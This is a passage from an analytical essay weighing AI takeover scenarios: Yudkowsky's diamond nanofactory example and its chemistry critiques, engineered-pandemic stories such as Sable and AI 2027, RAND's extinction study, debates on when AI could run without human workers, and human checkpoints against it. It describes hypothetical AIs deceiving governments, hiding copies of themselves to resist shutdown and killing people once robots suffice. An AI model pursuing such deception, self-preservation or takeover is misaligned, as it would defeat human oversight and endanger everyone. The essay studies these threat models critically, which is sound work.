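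Kokotajlo guessed that there was an 80 per cent chance that a diamondoid nanofactory was possible in principle, while titotal guessed between 0 and 10 per cent, because one unworkable step would make it impossible. Both raised their estimates to about 95 per cent if the machine could use any material, but they had different machines in mind. Kokotajlo meant a programmable, general-purpose factory far more impressive than ordinary life, while titotal meant anything that could copy itself and was more impressive than bacteria and viruses.

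Switching to softer materials may create a problem. Another reader, Muireall, noted that Drexler wanted diamond because it is stiff enough for a machine to place atoms precisely. In softer materials, molecules drift and reactions sometimes fail, so the machine needs ways to repair itself and recycle its mistakes, which makes it much more like a living cell.

Kokotajlo put the chance of some kind of very powerful nanofactory at roughly 50 per cent, and the chance of a diamondoid one at 5 per cent. He called these numbers wild guesses and said titotal's estimates were too.

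titotal thought that experiments would be the bottleneck for an AI working in secret. If it used human laboratories, it would have to go at a human pace. If it wanted to avoid them, it would need an automated laboratory, which people would have to build, probably over several years. Kokotajlo replied that he hadn't said the work would be secret. With an obedient nation to serve them, a million superintelligences might build the laboratory in less than a year, or a couple of years at most.

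titotal objected that the superintelligences might betray one another, and that someone in the obedient nation would warn the rest of the world. If the AIs could control people's minds well enough to prevent this, he asked, why would they need nanotechnology? This seems to be the most telling point in the exchange. In *AGI Ruin*, nanotechnology is how an AI with an email account gets power over the physical world. In Kokotajlo's version the AIs already have a country, and nanotechnology is what they do with it. His version is more plausible as an account of how someone might invent the technology, but it leaves the AI's rise to power to be explained in some other way.

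Another reader complained that titotal had framed his essay as an answer to fears about AI but spent most of it on what human researchers could do in the near future. titotal replied that he had investigated one method Yudkowsky had proposed and had never claimed to debunk AI risk as a whole.

### "Static cling"

Yudkowsky wrote that the word "diamondoid" made people panic about the lack of a known way to build diamond lattices, so he now mostly talked about "covalently bonded" bacteria instead. At TED he had already spoken of "covalently bonded equivalents of biology", which he contrasted with proteins held together by static cling.

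This annoyed titotal more than the first phrase had. Breaking a covalent bond, in which two atoms share electrons, typically takes hundreds of kilojoules per mole. Breaking a hydrogen bond takes around 10, and overcoming the van der Waals forces that Yudkowsky likened to static cling takes about 4 at most. In *Why Yudkowsky is wrong about covalently bonded equivalents*, titotal pointed out that covalent bonds run all the way along a protein chain, so bacteria are already full of them. He counted roughly 90 per cent covalent bonds and 10 per cent hydrogen bonds even in a typical folded sheet.

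Yudkowsky answered that a structure is only as strong as its weakest link. Steel beams joined with Scotch tape are only as strong as the tape. Similarly, when something cuts flesh, the strong bonds along the chains don't help much if the weak bonds between them give way first. He said he was addressing people who might think flesh is soft because living things have to be. He wanted to tell them that cells contain tiny machines held together by weak forces, and that stronger ones are physically possible.

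He argued that evolution hadn't produced them because it works by small changes that each have to be useful. A wheel and its bearing are useless without each other, so evolution rarely produces either, but an engineer can design both at once.

Yudkowsky had a reasonable point about the weakness of the forces that hold proteins in their folded shape. One reader cited an estimate that unfolding a typical protein takes between 21 and 63 kilojoules per mole, far less than breaking a single covalent bond. A computational protein engineer understood what Yudkowsky meant and thought the analogy was good, though literally false. titotal still thought it was reckless to say "instead of covalent bonds" about something full of them. He offered a two-sentence alternative, which said that proteins are long chains that fold up and are pinned in place by forces that are sometimes weak, whereas Drexler's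 machines could have strong bonds throughout.

Yudkowsky's argument was weaker for bone and diamond. He admitted that the bonds in bone are about as strong as those in diamond, so his explanation didn't work, and he attributed the difference between the materials mainly to fault lines and irregularity. Other readers told him that ordinary diamond is brittle and that bone absorbs blows better, which he said he hadn't expected.

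bhauth, a blogger who writes about chemistry, went through the reply line by line. Large pieces of material usually fail because cracks spread through them, at loads far below what their bonds could bear in a perfect crystal. Engineers therefore embed strong fibres in something more flexible, as evolution did with wood. Carbon fibre is stronger and more reliable than manufactured diamond film, and weight for weight some wood compares well with steel.

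bhauth's more important objection concerns how anything could grow diamond. Yudkowsky had suggested that enzymes might be able to make it and that evolution had simply never hit on the right few mutations. bhauth called this "very wrong". Adding carbon to diamond involves highly reactive intermediate molecules, and producing those takes extreme conditions that only a large container can hold. Bone, by contrast, forms from ions that dissolve in water.

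One reader asked why a cell couldn't do it, since cells join carbon atoms when they make fats. bhauth replied that in those reactions, neighbouring chemical groups stabilize the intermediate. Attaching a fourth carbon to a carbon atom that already has three is especially hard, and every atom inside a diamond has four carbon neighbours. The reader agreed that this would be very hard for an enzyme but could think of a few routes that might work. If bhauth is right, a beaker of proteins is a poor place to start building in diamond, and the step from the first factory to the second is the weakest part of Yudkowsky's route.

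It is less obvious that the AI needs such strong machines. Yudkowsky's reason was that they could rip open human cells, including any white blood cells that attacked the machines. But people can already make very strong materials without being able to kill everyone, and many bacteria kill people with ordinary proteins.

titotal didn't think evolution had found the best possible molecular machines. He thought that anyone in a hurry to build better ones, including an AI short of godlike powers, would do well to modify living cells. Yudkowsky's algae would be modified living cells too, at least to begin with.

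## Are engineered pathogens a more defensible example?

Even people who doubt that anyone could build a diamond factory out of proteins accept that microbes copy themselves, spread and kill, and most of them lived through a pandemic a few years ago. An advocate who names an engineered pandemic as the takeover mechanism therefore doesn't have to argue that the technology is physically possible.

Even people sceptical about AI tend to take pandemics seriously. Michael Vermeer, a scientist at the RAND Corporation, wrote in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* that pandemics and nuclear war are "real, tangible concerns", more so to him than AI doom. The Federation of American Scientists (2026) reported the views of experts who broadly agreed that advances in AI and biology are changing biological risk. Several pointed out that general-purpose chatbots could give more people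 the relevant knowledge. Others were thinking of specialized design tools, which might let skilled people do more harm than they can now.

When AI researchers' warnings of extinction made the news in September 2026, Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) named biological weapons among the first ways it might happen and didn't mention nanotechnology.

Much of the worry about engineered pathogens is about people using AI to make a weapon. A superintelligence acting for itself would differ from a terrorist because it would presumably want to keep running after the attack. Two scenarios from 2025 address this differently.

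### Sable and *AI 2027*

In Yudkowsky and Soares's *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the AI Sable spreads a disease that seems mild but later causes cancer, and people turn to AI for treatments. According to a LessWrong review of the book, only Sable can treat the disease, and only partially, so human institutions give it more and more computing power as they collapse. Sable uses the computing power to build robot workers that can replace people, and the microscopic factories come later.

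The other scenario is the "race" ending of *AI 2027*, a forecast in story form by Daniel Kokotajlo and others. An American AI and a Chinese one each persuade their own government that the other country is building terrifying weapons. Both governments then let the AIs run special factory zones, which are making a million new robots a month by the end of 2028. The two AIs agree on a joint successor, supposedly to keep the peace, and it inherits the bad goals of both. In 2030 it decides humans are in its way, kills most of them with biological weapons, and sends drones after the survivors.

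Sable attacks while it still needs people, so its disease has to leave enough of them alive and make them dependent. The AI in *AI 2027* waits until it needs nobody, and its disease has little to do with how it came to power. In that story, humans probably lost their last chance of control in December 2027, two and a half years before the disease. By then the AI had the government's trust, and it later acquired the factories and drones.

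Reviewers of the book disagreed sharply about the Sable story, though less about the disease than one might expect. In *The end is nigh* (2025), a Spectator review, James Ball called the book a blend of "third-rate sci-fi", poor technical analysis and worse geopolitics. He mentioned the cancer plot but gave no reason why it wouldn't work. He complained that the book skips over how we would get from today's AI to one that could do such things, and why safeguards would inevitably fail.

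The Argument's review *If someone builds it, will everyone die?* says the authors are at their strongest on whether a superintelligence could kill us. The reviewer, who has a five-year-old, never found that possibility implausible. Young children are amazed when a parent sees glue on the floor and their hands and works out what happened to the missing superglue. The reviewer thinks human plans to contain a superintelligence resemble a cookie raid planned by a crowd of five-year-olds.

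That is the unpredictable-opponent argument with a parent in place of Stockfish, and it would work equally well if Sable had used nanotechnology or bribery. It has a weakness that the chess version doesn't, since parents also start with the money, the car and the keys to the house. The reviewer doubted other parts of the book, especially the claim that companies would have to give a superintelligence long-term goals of its own.

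Neither review is much evidence about whether the disease would work, because neither reviewer examined the biology. Transformer's *Book Review* criticized the prose harshly but praised the book for explaining why it is futile to predict how a superintelligence would kill us. Clara Collier, in *More Was Possible* (2025), thought some elements of the Sable story sounded plausible, but noted that it still included the "Yudkowsky classic" of tiny molecular machines as strong as diamond.

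### "Plausible and easy to write"

In *Resources for Part II* on the book's website, Yudkowsky and Soares write that the story "isn't a prediction" and that a longer book would have explored several scenarios. Each choice in a story may seem plausible, they explain, but after a few choices the whole path becomes very unlikely. They think the outcome is easier to predict because many paths lead to it.

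In *Why did you pick this setup?*, they say they chose the setup because it was plausible and easy to write. They started the story close to the present because a later date would have required inventing more technology. They expect the real future to be stranger and full of details that no reader would accept in fiction. They say ten or a hundred stories might have been more convincing, but they had no room for them. They also chose an especially slow and comprehensible version of Sable's expansion, partly because a faster one would have felt less plausible to readers.

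The disclaimer doesn't apply equally to every part of the story. The authors say they wrote the ending as they did because it is their "actual best guess according to what's physically possible". That ending includes the microscopic factories, whereas the disease appears in the middle, which they slowed down for the reader's benefit. The book has therefore moved from nanotechnology to disease only for that part of the story.

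### Could a disease kill everyone?

Plagues have killed enormous numbers of people without coming close to killing everyone, because some people resist the infection, some never catch it, and others isolate themselves. At RAND, Vermeer led an engineer and a mathematician in looking for ways around these limits. They published their report, *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, in May 2025.

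The team started from the hypothesis that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat, because humans are too adaptable, numerous and dispersed. It then tried to disprove this by working out how an AI might exploit nuclear weapons, pathogens or climate change. A scenario counted only if every human died, so the collapse of civilization with a few million survivors didn't qualify. The team considered only whether an AI could kill everyone and left aside whether it would try.

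One workable scenario would refute this hypothesis, but showing that three scenarios are unworkable would not prove it, because an AI might use some other method.

The team found no plausible way for nuclear weapons to cause extinction, even if an AI could launch all of the world's roughly 12,000 warheads. Climate change was more dangerous than the team expected, because some industrial gases are far more potent than carbon dioxide. The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025) quotes the report as calling this route "a true extinction threat and a potential falsification of our hypothesis", although it was unclear what an AI would add to it.

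Vermeer writes in his article that the team considered pandemics a plausible extinction threat. The report, as quoted by The Sociable, is more guarded. The team could not determine whether the pathogen scenario was a likely extinction risk, but could not rule it out.

Vermeer calculates that a disease that killed 99.99 per cent of humanity would leave more than 800,000 people alive, and he thinks a few thousand could eventually revive the species. To leave only 5,000 survivors, an attacker would have to kill all but about one person in 1.6 million. But if the 800,000 were scattered evenly, a city of a million people would have only a hundred left, and they would have to find food and each other.

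Vermeer's team thought an attack could probably kill nearly 100 per cent of the people it reached. The main limitation was that it wouldn't reach everyone, because communities would isolate themselves once they understood what was happening.

It is hard to judge how well people could avoid infection by an engineered pathogen. RAND's *The New Bioweapons* treats COVID-19 as a test that the world's defences failed. The virus reached Antarctic research stations and isolated tribes in the Amazon, and by the end of 2022 it had infected three out of four Americans. But most people who caught COVID-19 survived, and many accepted the risk for work, school or a holiday. They would not accept that risk with a disease that killed nearly everyone who caught it, if they learned how deadly it was in time.

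The RAND report notes that an attacker could also combine a disease with other methods, and that a shrunken population would be less able to survive the next natural disaster. In *AI 2027*, drones kill the survivors. These replies make extinction easier to imagine, but they require an AI that can still act after society has collapsed.

That is one of four capabilities that the team concluded an AI would need. It would have to

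- have the objective of causing extinction;
- control the key physical systems that create the threat;
- persuade or deceive people into helping it and hiding what it was doing;
- survive and operate without human maintainers.

The team concluded that the attempt would fail if the AI lacked any one of these. Vermeer considers it plausible that someone could create an AI with all four, perhaps without meaning to.

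The Existential Risk Observatory's *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction* (2025) objects that the RAND team set the wrong threshold, since an AI could take control first and kill everyone later, by any method. Conquerors seldom kill all their new subjects. In 1940 the German bombing of Rotterdam killed about 1,150 people, and a country of 9 million surrendered. The Observatory also asks why a superintelligence would limit itself to the three technologies RAND considered.

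The first point is good, since an AI could take over the world without causing extinction, and the RAND figures are of little use in judging how hard that would be. Rotterdam is a less convincing example. The Dutch knew who was bombing them and could expect the bombing to stop if they surrendered, and the German army was already in the country. An AI that spread a disease in secret could not also use it to demand surrender, and if it announced itself, people would know which computers to switch off.

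### Who would run the power stations?

AI Impacts raises another objection: "Murdering all humans is suicide for the TAI" (transformative AI). AI systems run on electricity from a grid whose power plants need people to operate them and others to make replacement parts. If everyone died tomorrow, the plants would eventually fail and the AI would shut down too.

This was also Yudkowsky's reason for preferring nanotechnology to a pandemic as his example.

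Advocates have several ways around the problem. One reader who discussed it with Yudkowsky had tried a version in which the AI also controls a medicine that holds the disease off without curing it, and uses the medicine to keep a small, obedient workforce. The Sable story is similar. Another participant thought that a superintelligence could rebuild what it needed with existing robots. In *AI 2027*, according to its own summary, the AI waits until there are enough robots before releasing the bioweapon.

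In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, Ajeya Cotra and Timothy B. Lee debate how long an AI would have to wait before it no longer needed people. Cotra, who works at the AI evaluation group METR, defines self-sufficient AI as AI systems and machines that could keep growing their own population if every human died. They would have to repair the power plants, mine the quartz, and make the chips and robots. She thinks this is more likely than not within ten years. Lee, a journalist who has written a lot about robots, gives it less than a 10 per cent chance within twenty. His median is fifty years, and he puts the chance that it never happens at 10 or 20 per cent.

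Lee's pessimism about robots comes partly from a visit, six years before the debate, to a company whose wheeled robots delivered lunch on a university campus. They worked well, and he wrote that they seemed about to be everywhere. The company has grown a great deal since, but its robots are still not everywhere, and he can't say exactly why. Humanoid robots also have clumsy hands and short battery life, and they need frequent repairs. Lee would expect it to take another ten to twenty years to get from a good prototype to 100 million or a billion cheap, durable humanoid robots.

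Cotra thinks that robots are limited more by their brains than by their bodies, and that their brains are improving quickly. As she understands it, manufacturers already make thousands or tens of thousands of humanoid robots. If they made 10,000 in the first year, doubled production every year and never scrapped any, they would have built about 10 million after ten years and would pass 100 million during the fourteenth. Steady doubling is therefore compatible with either forecast, depending on how many robots an AI needs and whether today's robots are good enough to count as the start of the trend, which Cotra and Lee disagree about.

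They also disagree about know-how. Lee suspects that if everyone in the semiconductor industry vanished and left the machines and textbooks behind, the rest of humanity might take decades to restart the factories, because much of what the workers know about each machine isn't written down. Cotra replies that companies will have trained AI to do this work by then because it is profitable, or that the AI will be clever enough to learn by trial and error.

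An AI that spared some people could act sooner. Lee accepts that an AI could in theory run a society through humans who wore cameras and earpieces and followed its instructions, a decade or more before robots could replace them. Cotra wonders whether a few thousand people would be enough. Lee thinks it would take far more, perhaps tens of millions, because the work is spread worldwide. For example, if robots can do all but 1 per cent of a job at a mine in Chile, someone still has to be there to do the rest.

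Fifty million people are only about 0.6 per cent of humanity, so on Lee's figures an AI could still kill almost everyone. But the survivors would have to be the right people in the right places, with food and a reason to go to work, and a pandemic is a poor way to select them.

The infrastructure objection is the most serious one to the disease story, and each way round it has a drawback. The AI can wait for robots, but that may take decades and gives people time to notice that something is wrong. It can keep a human workforce, which might rebel. Or it can invent its own tiny self-copying machines, as with Yudkowsky's repurposed algae. Cotra doesn't think anyone can put a very low probability on that last route, but it brings back the technology that the disease was supposed to replace. Switching the example from nanotechnology to pathogens therefore avoids a dispute about chemistry but raises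 another about robots.

### Would better biosecurity be enough?

A listener who accepts the disease story may conclude that the world needs better defences against disease. Vermeer himself recommends better pandemic surveillance. Shenk, Chessen and colleagues (2026), in *Infinite Potential*, proposed early-warning systems for biological threats after a series of RAND exercises about advanced AI. According to Axios' *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* (2026), another RAND report set out nine measures to keep dangerous information and materials away from attackers, detect misuse, and deter people from trying. The report's lead author thought AI had not yet crossed most of the dangerous thresholds.

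Someone who hears all this could reasonably conclude that AI is a biosecurity problem with a list of solutions. Yudkowsky's worry about "Hollywood movie plots" was partly about this reaction.

Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, makes a more ambitious version of the objection in *My response to AI 2027* (2025). He writes that "bio doom is far from the slam-dunk" that *AI 2027* describes. In that scenario, only one side gets extraordinary powers from AI. Buterin asks what would happen if the defenders had them too, through AI that runs on people's own machines and is loyal to them.

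In a LessWrong discussion of Buterin's response, Kokotajlo answered that in this ending nobody figures out how to make an AI loyal to anyone. He added that academics or small companies might manage it in 2028 with a weaker system, but that would be too late, and the leading AI might well sabotage their work. So the two men disagree mainly about whether people will have AI they can trust by the time they need it, which an expert on infectious disease could not settle.

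The more ordinary measures have the same problem. They should help against a terrorist with a chatbot, and against an AI that has to act in secret with little money. They would help much less against the AI in *AI 2027*, because officials would probably have put it in charge of the early-warning system. An advocate can also repeat the unpredictable-opponent argument, as with Sable's locked laboratory, and say that a superintelligence would choose another route.

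### Publishing a convincing route

Sceptics often want more than an outline. One reader of the Existential Risk Observatory's reply to RAND said a concrete example would have helped. Another thought the first step should be to name a strategy an AI could use.

If a plan for an engineered pathogen were complete and sound enough to persuade a sceptical biologist that an AI could carry it out, some of it would probably also help a human murderer. The physicist Michael Nielsen has raised this problem about a pathogen scenario of his own. An advocate can safely describe a nanotechnology scenario in as much detail as he likes, because nobody knows how to build the machines. Disease is a good example because it needs no far-off technology, but that is also why the details are dangerous. RAND's nine measures include managing access to information that could help someone carry out such an attack.

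Publishing such a plan would probably be irresponsible. It could cause enormous harm, and the benefit would be winning an argument about one mechanism out of many.

This makes the public debate uneven, because critics can publish every obstacle they think of, while advocates have to keep quiet about some of the ways around them. The public can't distinguish an advocate who is withholding a dangerous plan from one who doesn't have a plan. A stranger therefore has no more reason to believe "I know how, but I can't tell you" than "You would lose, and I can't tell you how."

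Advocates could show the details in confidence to a few biologists with no stake in the argument, who would then publish only their verdict. Readers would have to trust the biologists, as they already do with other secret work on weapons. The RAND report is a partial model, because it describes what an attacker would have to achieve and what would make it difficult, without giving instructions.

Much of the disagreement also doesn't involve dangerous biology. Cotra and Lee could argue in public about robot hands, Chilean mines and Taiwanese chip factories without helping anyone make a weapon. Vermeer's team, which began as sceptics, was already willing to believe that a pathogen could kill nearly everyone it reached. An advocate can leave that step vague and concentrate on how the AI would keep its computers running afterwards, which is harder to explain.

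## If one step is refuted, how much of the case falls?

If titotal is right that nobody can get from a beaker of proteins to machines made of diamond, Yudkowsky's nanotechnology story fails, but he never expected events to follow it exactly. How much of the rest of the case fails depends on what he was using the story to show.

### Would and could

Explaining how an AI *would* take over requires a forecast, but one workable method is enough to show how it *could*. Some advocates think that most people who ask the first question mean the second.

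At TED, Anderson asked Yudkowsky how an AI could destroy humanity. Yudkowsky's comparison with a chess program explained why he couldn't give a forecast, but it gave a doubter no reason to think that an AI on the internet could get hold of anything in the physical world.

A dull example is usually best for showing that something is possible. If someone doubted that an AI could make ice cubes, you could point out that it could order an ice maker online and pay somebody to plug it in, even if you didn't believe it would. Similarly, an advocate can point out that an AI could break into phones, payment terminals, cars and electricity meters, and shut them down until people did what it wanted. Human hackers have already done things like this, so the listener doesn't have to assume any new technology.

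Mundane examples also prove less. Hijacking every electricity meter in the country would be a disaster, but it wouldn't show that an AI could keep the power stations running after killing everyone. Self-copying nanomachines would come much closer to showing that, but only if they worked, and a listener who doubts the takeover will probably doubt the nanomachines too.

A forecast fails if any of its steps fails. The claim that some method exists can still hold after one method is refuted, but you need a reason to believe it that doesn't depend on that method. If you think one of a bunch of keys opens a door and the first key doesn't work, you still have reason to try the others if you have seen the caretaker open the door with that bunch, but not if your only reason was that the first key looked about the right size.

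The same is true of takeover. An advocate might believe that a superintelligence could win because there are several plausible routes, or because people have so often used intelligence to get power over other species. Those reasons still hold if nanotechnology fails. But an advocate who relied entirely on Drexler's calculations would have no grounds left for saying that takeover is possible, even though it might still be.

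One advocate imagined a world in which a car killed Drexler before he thought of nanotechnology. People there, never having heard of it, might look at the prospects for cyberwar, decide that humans can fight cyberwars too, and conclude that AI wasn't much of a threat. This is a fair warning about judging an AI by a list of known methods, but the example assumes that nanotechnology works, and if it doesn't, those people haven't missed anything.

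### Local and general rebuttals

A local rebuttal defeats only one mechanism, while a general rebuttal would defeat many. titotal's essay contains both. The simulated carbon tools fuse when they meet, which matters only to someone who wants to build with those tools. The slowness of experiments is a problem for almost any new physical technology, including ones nobody has thought of yet. He notes that an AI learning Go can play a hundred thousand games a minute, but no laboratory can run experiments nearly that fast.

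The strongest general rebuttals come from physics. One reader of the essay pointed out that no AI, however clever, could crash the Moon into the Earth. The reader thought a similar argument against nanomachines might compare the energy needed to form certain bonds with the energy a machine that small could store. If the machine couldn't store enough, that would rule out every design of that size that lacks an outside source of power.

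Another reader made a similar argument, estimating that a solar-powered swarm would need thousands of years to convert even 1 per cent of the atmosphere's carbon dioxide into diamond. The estimate was based on the energy that conversion takes and the sunlight that reaches the Earth, but the reader's own figures give about 45 days. Someone else asked whether a swarm would need to convert anywhere near 1 per cent to kill everyone. Even a correct version of the argument would not apply to a pathogen.

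Some critics attack assumptions that every takeover mechanism shares. *Humanity in the Age of AI* (El Louadi, 2025) challenges both *AI 2027* and *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* by examining their reasoning from an intelligence explosion to superintelligence to lethal misalignment. If a critic can refute a step in that reasoning, the dispute about mechanisms hardly matters, because there will be no hostile superintelligence to use one.

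General rebuttals help a critic more than local ones, but they are much harder to establish. Anyone who has worked in a laboratory knows that experiments are slow, but they don't know from that work whether a superintelligence could succeed with fewer experiments.

People have very little evidence for judging this. One reader asked titotal to imagine 10,000 of the smartest scientists and engineers, with perfect memories, a billion years to think, limited computing power and effectively no interesting experiments. The reader guessed that they would have about a 40 per cent chance of working out how to build the nanomachines. The scenario helps separate thinking from experimenting, but it would be hard to refute somebody who put the chance at 2 per cent.

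### An example with numbers

Some invented numbers show how differently the two kinds of rebuttal can affect the case. Let G be the claim that slow experiments defeat any new physical technology an AI might try, and suppose you give G a probability of 0.2. If G is true, you think takeover is feasible with probability 0.2, since the AI might manage with existing technology. If G is false, you put it at 0.9. Your overall probability that takeover is feasible is then

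0.2 × 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.76

Nanotechnology is certain to fail if G is true. If G is false, it still fails with probability 0.6, because the tools might stick together or something else might go wrong. The overall probability that it fails is therefore

0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.68

Now suppose you learn that nanotechnology fails, but not why. Of the 0.68, G accounts for 0.2, so the probability of G rises to 0.2 / 0.68, or about 0.29. The probability that takeover is feasible becomes

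0.294 × 0.2 + 0.706 × 0.9 ≈ 0.69

The critic has ruled out the most famous mechanism and lowered your estimate by only 0.07. If the critic had proved G instead, your estimate would have dropped to 0.2.

The reason for the failure matters too. If the critic shows that the tools stick together, and you think this was equally likely whether or not G is true, you have learned nothing about G and your estimate stays at 0.76.

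All this assumes that if you already knew whether G was true, learning that nanotechnology had failed wouldn't further change your estimate that takeover is feasible. That assumption is generous to the advocate, because nanotechnology was supposed to be one of the ways an AI could win. Suppose instead that takeover would certainly be feasible if nanotechnology worked. Nanotechnology works with probability 0.32, so those cases make up 0.32 of your original 0.76. If it fails, you lose them and are left with 0.44 out of 0.68, or about 0.65. The estimate has now fallen by 0.11, more than before, but takeover is still more likely to be feasible than not.

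Repeated failures do much more damage. Suppose the advocate names other technologies with the same chances as nanotechnology, and that their failures are independent of one another once you know whether G is true. Under the original assumption, your estimates would change like this:

| What you learn | Probability of G | Probability that takeover is feasible |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 0.20 | 0.76 |
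| Nanotechnology fails because its tools stick together | 0.20 | 0.76 |
| Nanotechnology fails, for an unknown reason | 0.29 | 0.69 |
| Three technologies fail, for unknown reasons | 0.54 | 0.52 |
| Ten technologies fail, for unknown reasons | 0.98 | 0.22 |
| G is true | 1.00 | 0.20 |

An advocate who keeps replacing failed examples therefore can't stay equally confident forever. But the failed examples have to be really different from each other. Ten ways of building with diamond, for instance, might all fail because of one problem with diamond.

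Readers of titotal's essay had much the same argument without the arithmetic. One compared Yudkowsky to Alice, a passenger who keeps insisting that her ship will sink because its boilers will explode. When an expert shows that the boilers are fine, she says the ship will hit a sandbar instead. The reader thought Alice might still be right, but that you should now believe her somewhat less.

Another reader thought the story left out the important part, that somebody on board wanted to sink the ship. He made the saboteur MacGyver, the television hero who can escape from anything with a paper clip. Exploding the boilers was only one example of what MacGyver might do, so if this reader had put the chance of sinking at 56.4 per cent before hearing from the expert, he would not change it afterwards. The writer who invented Alice replied that the number surely ought to fall if MacGyver's ten most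 promising plans all turned out to be impossible, so one failure should lower it a little.

The arithmetic supports Alice's inventor, but the change can be too small to notice. If you gave G a probability of only 0.01, the failure of nanotechnology would lower your estimate from about 0.893 to 0.888. The two readers could both be reasoning well and disagree only about how likely one obstacle is to stop all of MacGyver's plans.

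Suppose a reader predicts that Stockfish will win from a certain chess position, writes down ten moves it might play, tries them himself and loses. This should hardly reduce your confidence that Stockfish would win, because that confidence came from Stockfish's results and not from the reader's analysis. People have no such results for a superintelligence, so confidence that it would win depends more on the sample moves, and their failure should matter more.

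### When is it fair to attack the example?

In *Two Forms of the Straw Man* (2006), Talisse and Aikin identified a form of the straw man fallacy now usually called the weak man. You commit it when you pick the weakest argument your opponent actually made, defeat it, and act as though you had defeated the rest. In an ordinary straw man, you attack something your opponent never said.

*Don't Feed The Trolls* (2014) illustrates this with an argument about local food. One person favours it because it needs less fertilizer made from oil, doesn't have to travel across the country, and supports local farmers. The other replies that the fuel savings in transport are tiny, so the whole movement is ludicrous. The reply may be right about transport fuel, but it doesn't address the fertilizer or the farmers.

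The numbers above show why this kind of selection is misleading. Suppose an advocate names three technologies and a critic looks for one that fails. Even if G is false, there is a 94 per cent chance that at least one fails. If you hear only that the critic found one, your estimate should fall only from 0.76 to about 0.75.

According to titotal, Émile Torres, a prominent opponent of the effective altruism movement, cited the phrase "diamondoid bacteria" as a reason to dismiss AI risk and called it "patently ridiculous". If that were Torres's only reason, it would be a weak man, meaning that Torres would be dismissing the whole case by attacking a weak part of it. titotal's own conclusion was only about the diamondoid bacteria mechanism.

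Attacking a weak argument is sometimes reasonable. *Don't Feed The Trolls* acknowledges that refuting a weak argument many people believe can help them move on to better ones. The fallacy is using the refutation to end the discussion or to suggest that the other side isn't worth listening to.

It is also fair to attack an example that the author relied on. Yudkowsky says nanotechnology is the example he usually gives, so critics who focus on it aren't cherry-picking. *A critique of AI takeover scenarios*, which responds to articles by Cotra, Yudkowsky and Holden Karnofsky, treats the plausibility of a takeover as critical to their argument. When authors publish scenarios to make a takeover seem plausible, critics can reasonably check those scenarios.

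It is less clear what Yudkowsky relied on nanotechnology for. He often says that his general case doesn't depend on it. But one reader of titotal's essay thought that easy nanotechnology was essential to the story in which everyone dies without warning and the AI takes over unopposed. That seems right, because without it the AI has to build robots or keep human workers, which gives people more time to notice. Refuting the nanotechnology step may therefore do little damage to the claim that a superintelligence would win, but a lot to the claim that nobody would see it coming.

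Defenders can make the opposite mistake of replacing someone's argument with a better one and then treating critics of the original as if they had missed the point. *Don't Feed The Trolls* calls this the iron man. In one of its examples, Eric Cantor, a Republican politician, denied in a television interview that Ronald Reagan had ever raised taxes. A blogger defended him by pointing out that tax rates were much lower by the end of Reagan's presidency. That was a different claim, and it made the interviewer look ignorant even though she had been right.

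Diamondoid bacteria can be reinterpreted in a similar way. One reader took the phrase as shorthand for combining what evolution can make with what engineers can make, for example in cells that use diamond or carbon nanotubes. This is more plausible than a diamond factory that starts in a beaker, and it deserves its own answer. But titotal was answering what Yudkowsky wrote, and a more plausible version suggested later doesn't make that answer wrong.

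### Checkpoints

Another objection to the whole case is that people could stop an AI at many points, whatever mechanism it chose. Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues raised this objection in *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk* (2023). They accepted for the sake of argument that superintelligence was possible, and asked what else would have to happen before it could kill everyone.

The AI would need people until the whole economy was automated, and people would have a chance to stop at each major step towards that. Richards and colleagues expect that, until then, a superintelligence would see that it depends on us, as we depend on the plants that produce our oxygen, and would try to preserve us. It could kill huge numbers of people if it controlled weapons of mass destruction, but governments would first have to build weapons that an AI could operate, and people could oppose that.

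They also considered whether the AI could manipulate people into building what it needed. They proposed teaching people about AI and developing software against manipulation, as we already do against phishing emails. This would help against today's scammers, but it is a weak defence against something much better at persuasion than any human. They admit that trying to predict the AI's tactics wouldn't provide concrete ways to stop them.

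Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, set out the argument premise by premise. A dangerous superintelligence has to pass several checkpoints, and at each one humans have an opportunity to prevent or reduce the danger. Humans therefore have the ability to prevent it. The checkpoints are:

- whether to build a superintelligence at all;
- whether to give up control of the resources it needs;
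- whether to develop a fully automated economy;
- whether to give it access to weapons of mass destruction;
- whether to shut it down once it becomes a threat.

Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, relied on the last of these checkpoints in 2016 when he asked, "Don't you think humans would notice this happening?" He thought they would then turn the computers off. The psychologist Steven Pinker preferred the first checkpoint, and his advice about an all-powerful, malevolent computer was "don't build one".

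Swoboda and colleagues have little confidence in the last four, because by then the superintelligence exists. It could make money on the financial markets, impersonate people, shape public opinion and hack into military networks. It could also store copies of itself in many places before anyone tried to switch it off, or make itself so important to the power grid that switching it off would cause chaos.

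This answers some checkpoints better than others. Hidden copies would make a shutdown very difficult, but they would need computers, which people currently make and maintain. Many of those people would keep working for pay without knowing who was paying them, so an AI might control a great deal without an automated economy. But it couldn't kill its workers without solving the problem that Cotra and Lee argued about. The automated economy therefore seems to be a serious checkpoint on the way to extinction and a much weaker one on the way to power.

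Swoboda and colleagues find Pinker's checkpoint more promising, but it would require people to recognize that they were about to build something dangerous and then agree not to. AI systems have gained abilities that their developers didn't predict, and researchers still struggle to work out what happens inside them. Companies could also profit from going ahead. In 2023 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter calling for a six-month pause in AI development, but no leading lab joined it.

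The argument also gives too little reason to think that having an opportunity means being able to use it. A club player who loses to Stockfish in 40 moves had 40 opportunities to play something better, but couldn't tell which moves were mistakes until it was too late.

The number of checkpoints can also be misleading. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that people have a 50 per cent chance of stopping the AI at each of five checkpoints. If those chances are independent, the AI gets past all five about 3 per cent of the time. But if people let it through at every checkpoint for the same reason, such as trust in the AI, it gets past all five half the time. *AI 2027* is closer to the second case, since both governments already trust their AIs.

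### Movie-plot threats

Some of these checkpoints would block every mechanism, while others would block only a few. If nobody builds a superintelligence, none of the mechanisms can occur, whether they involve nanotechnology, a virus or anything else. If people build one but keep it away from biological laboratories, they block the virus but not every other mechanism.

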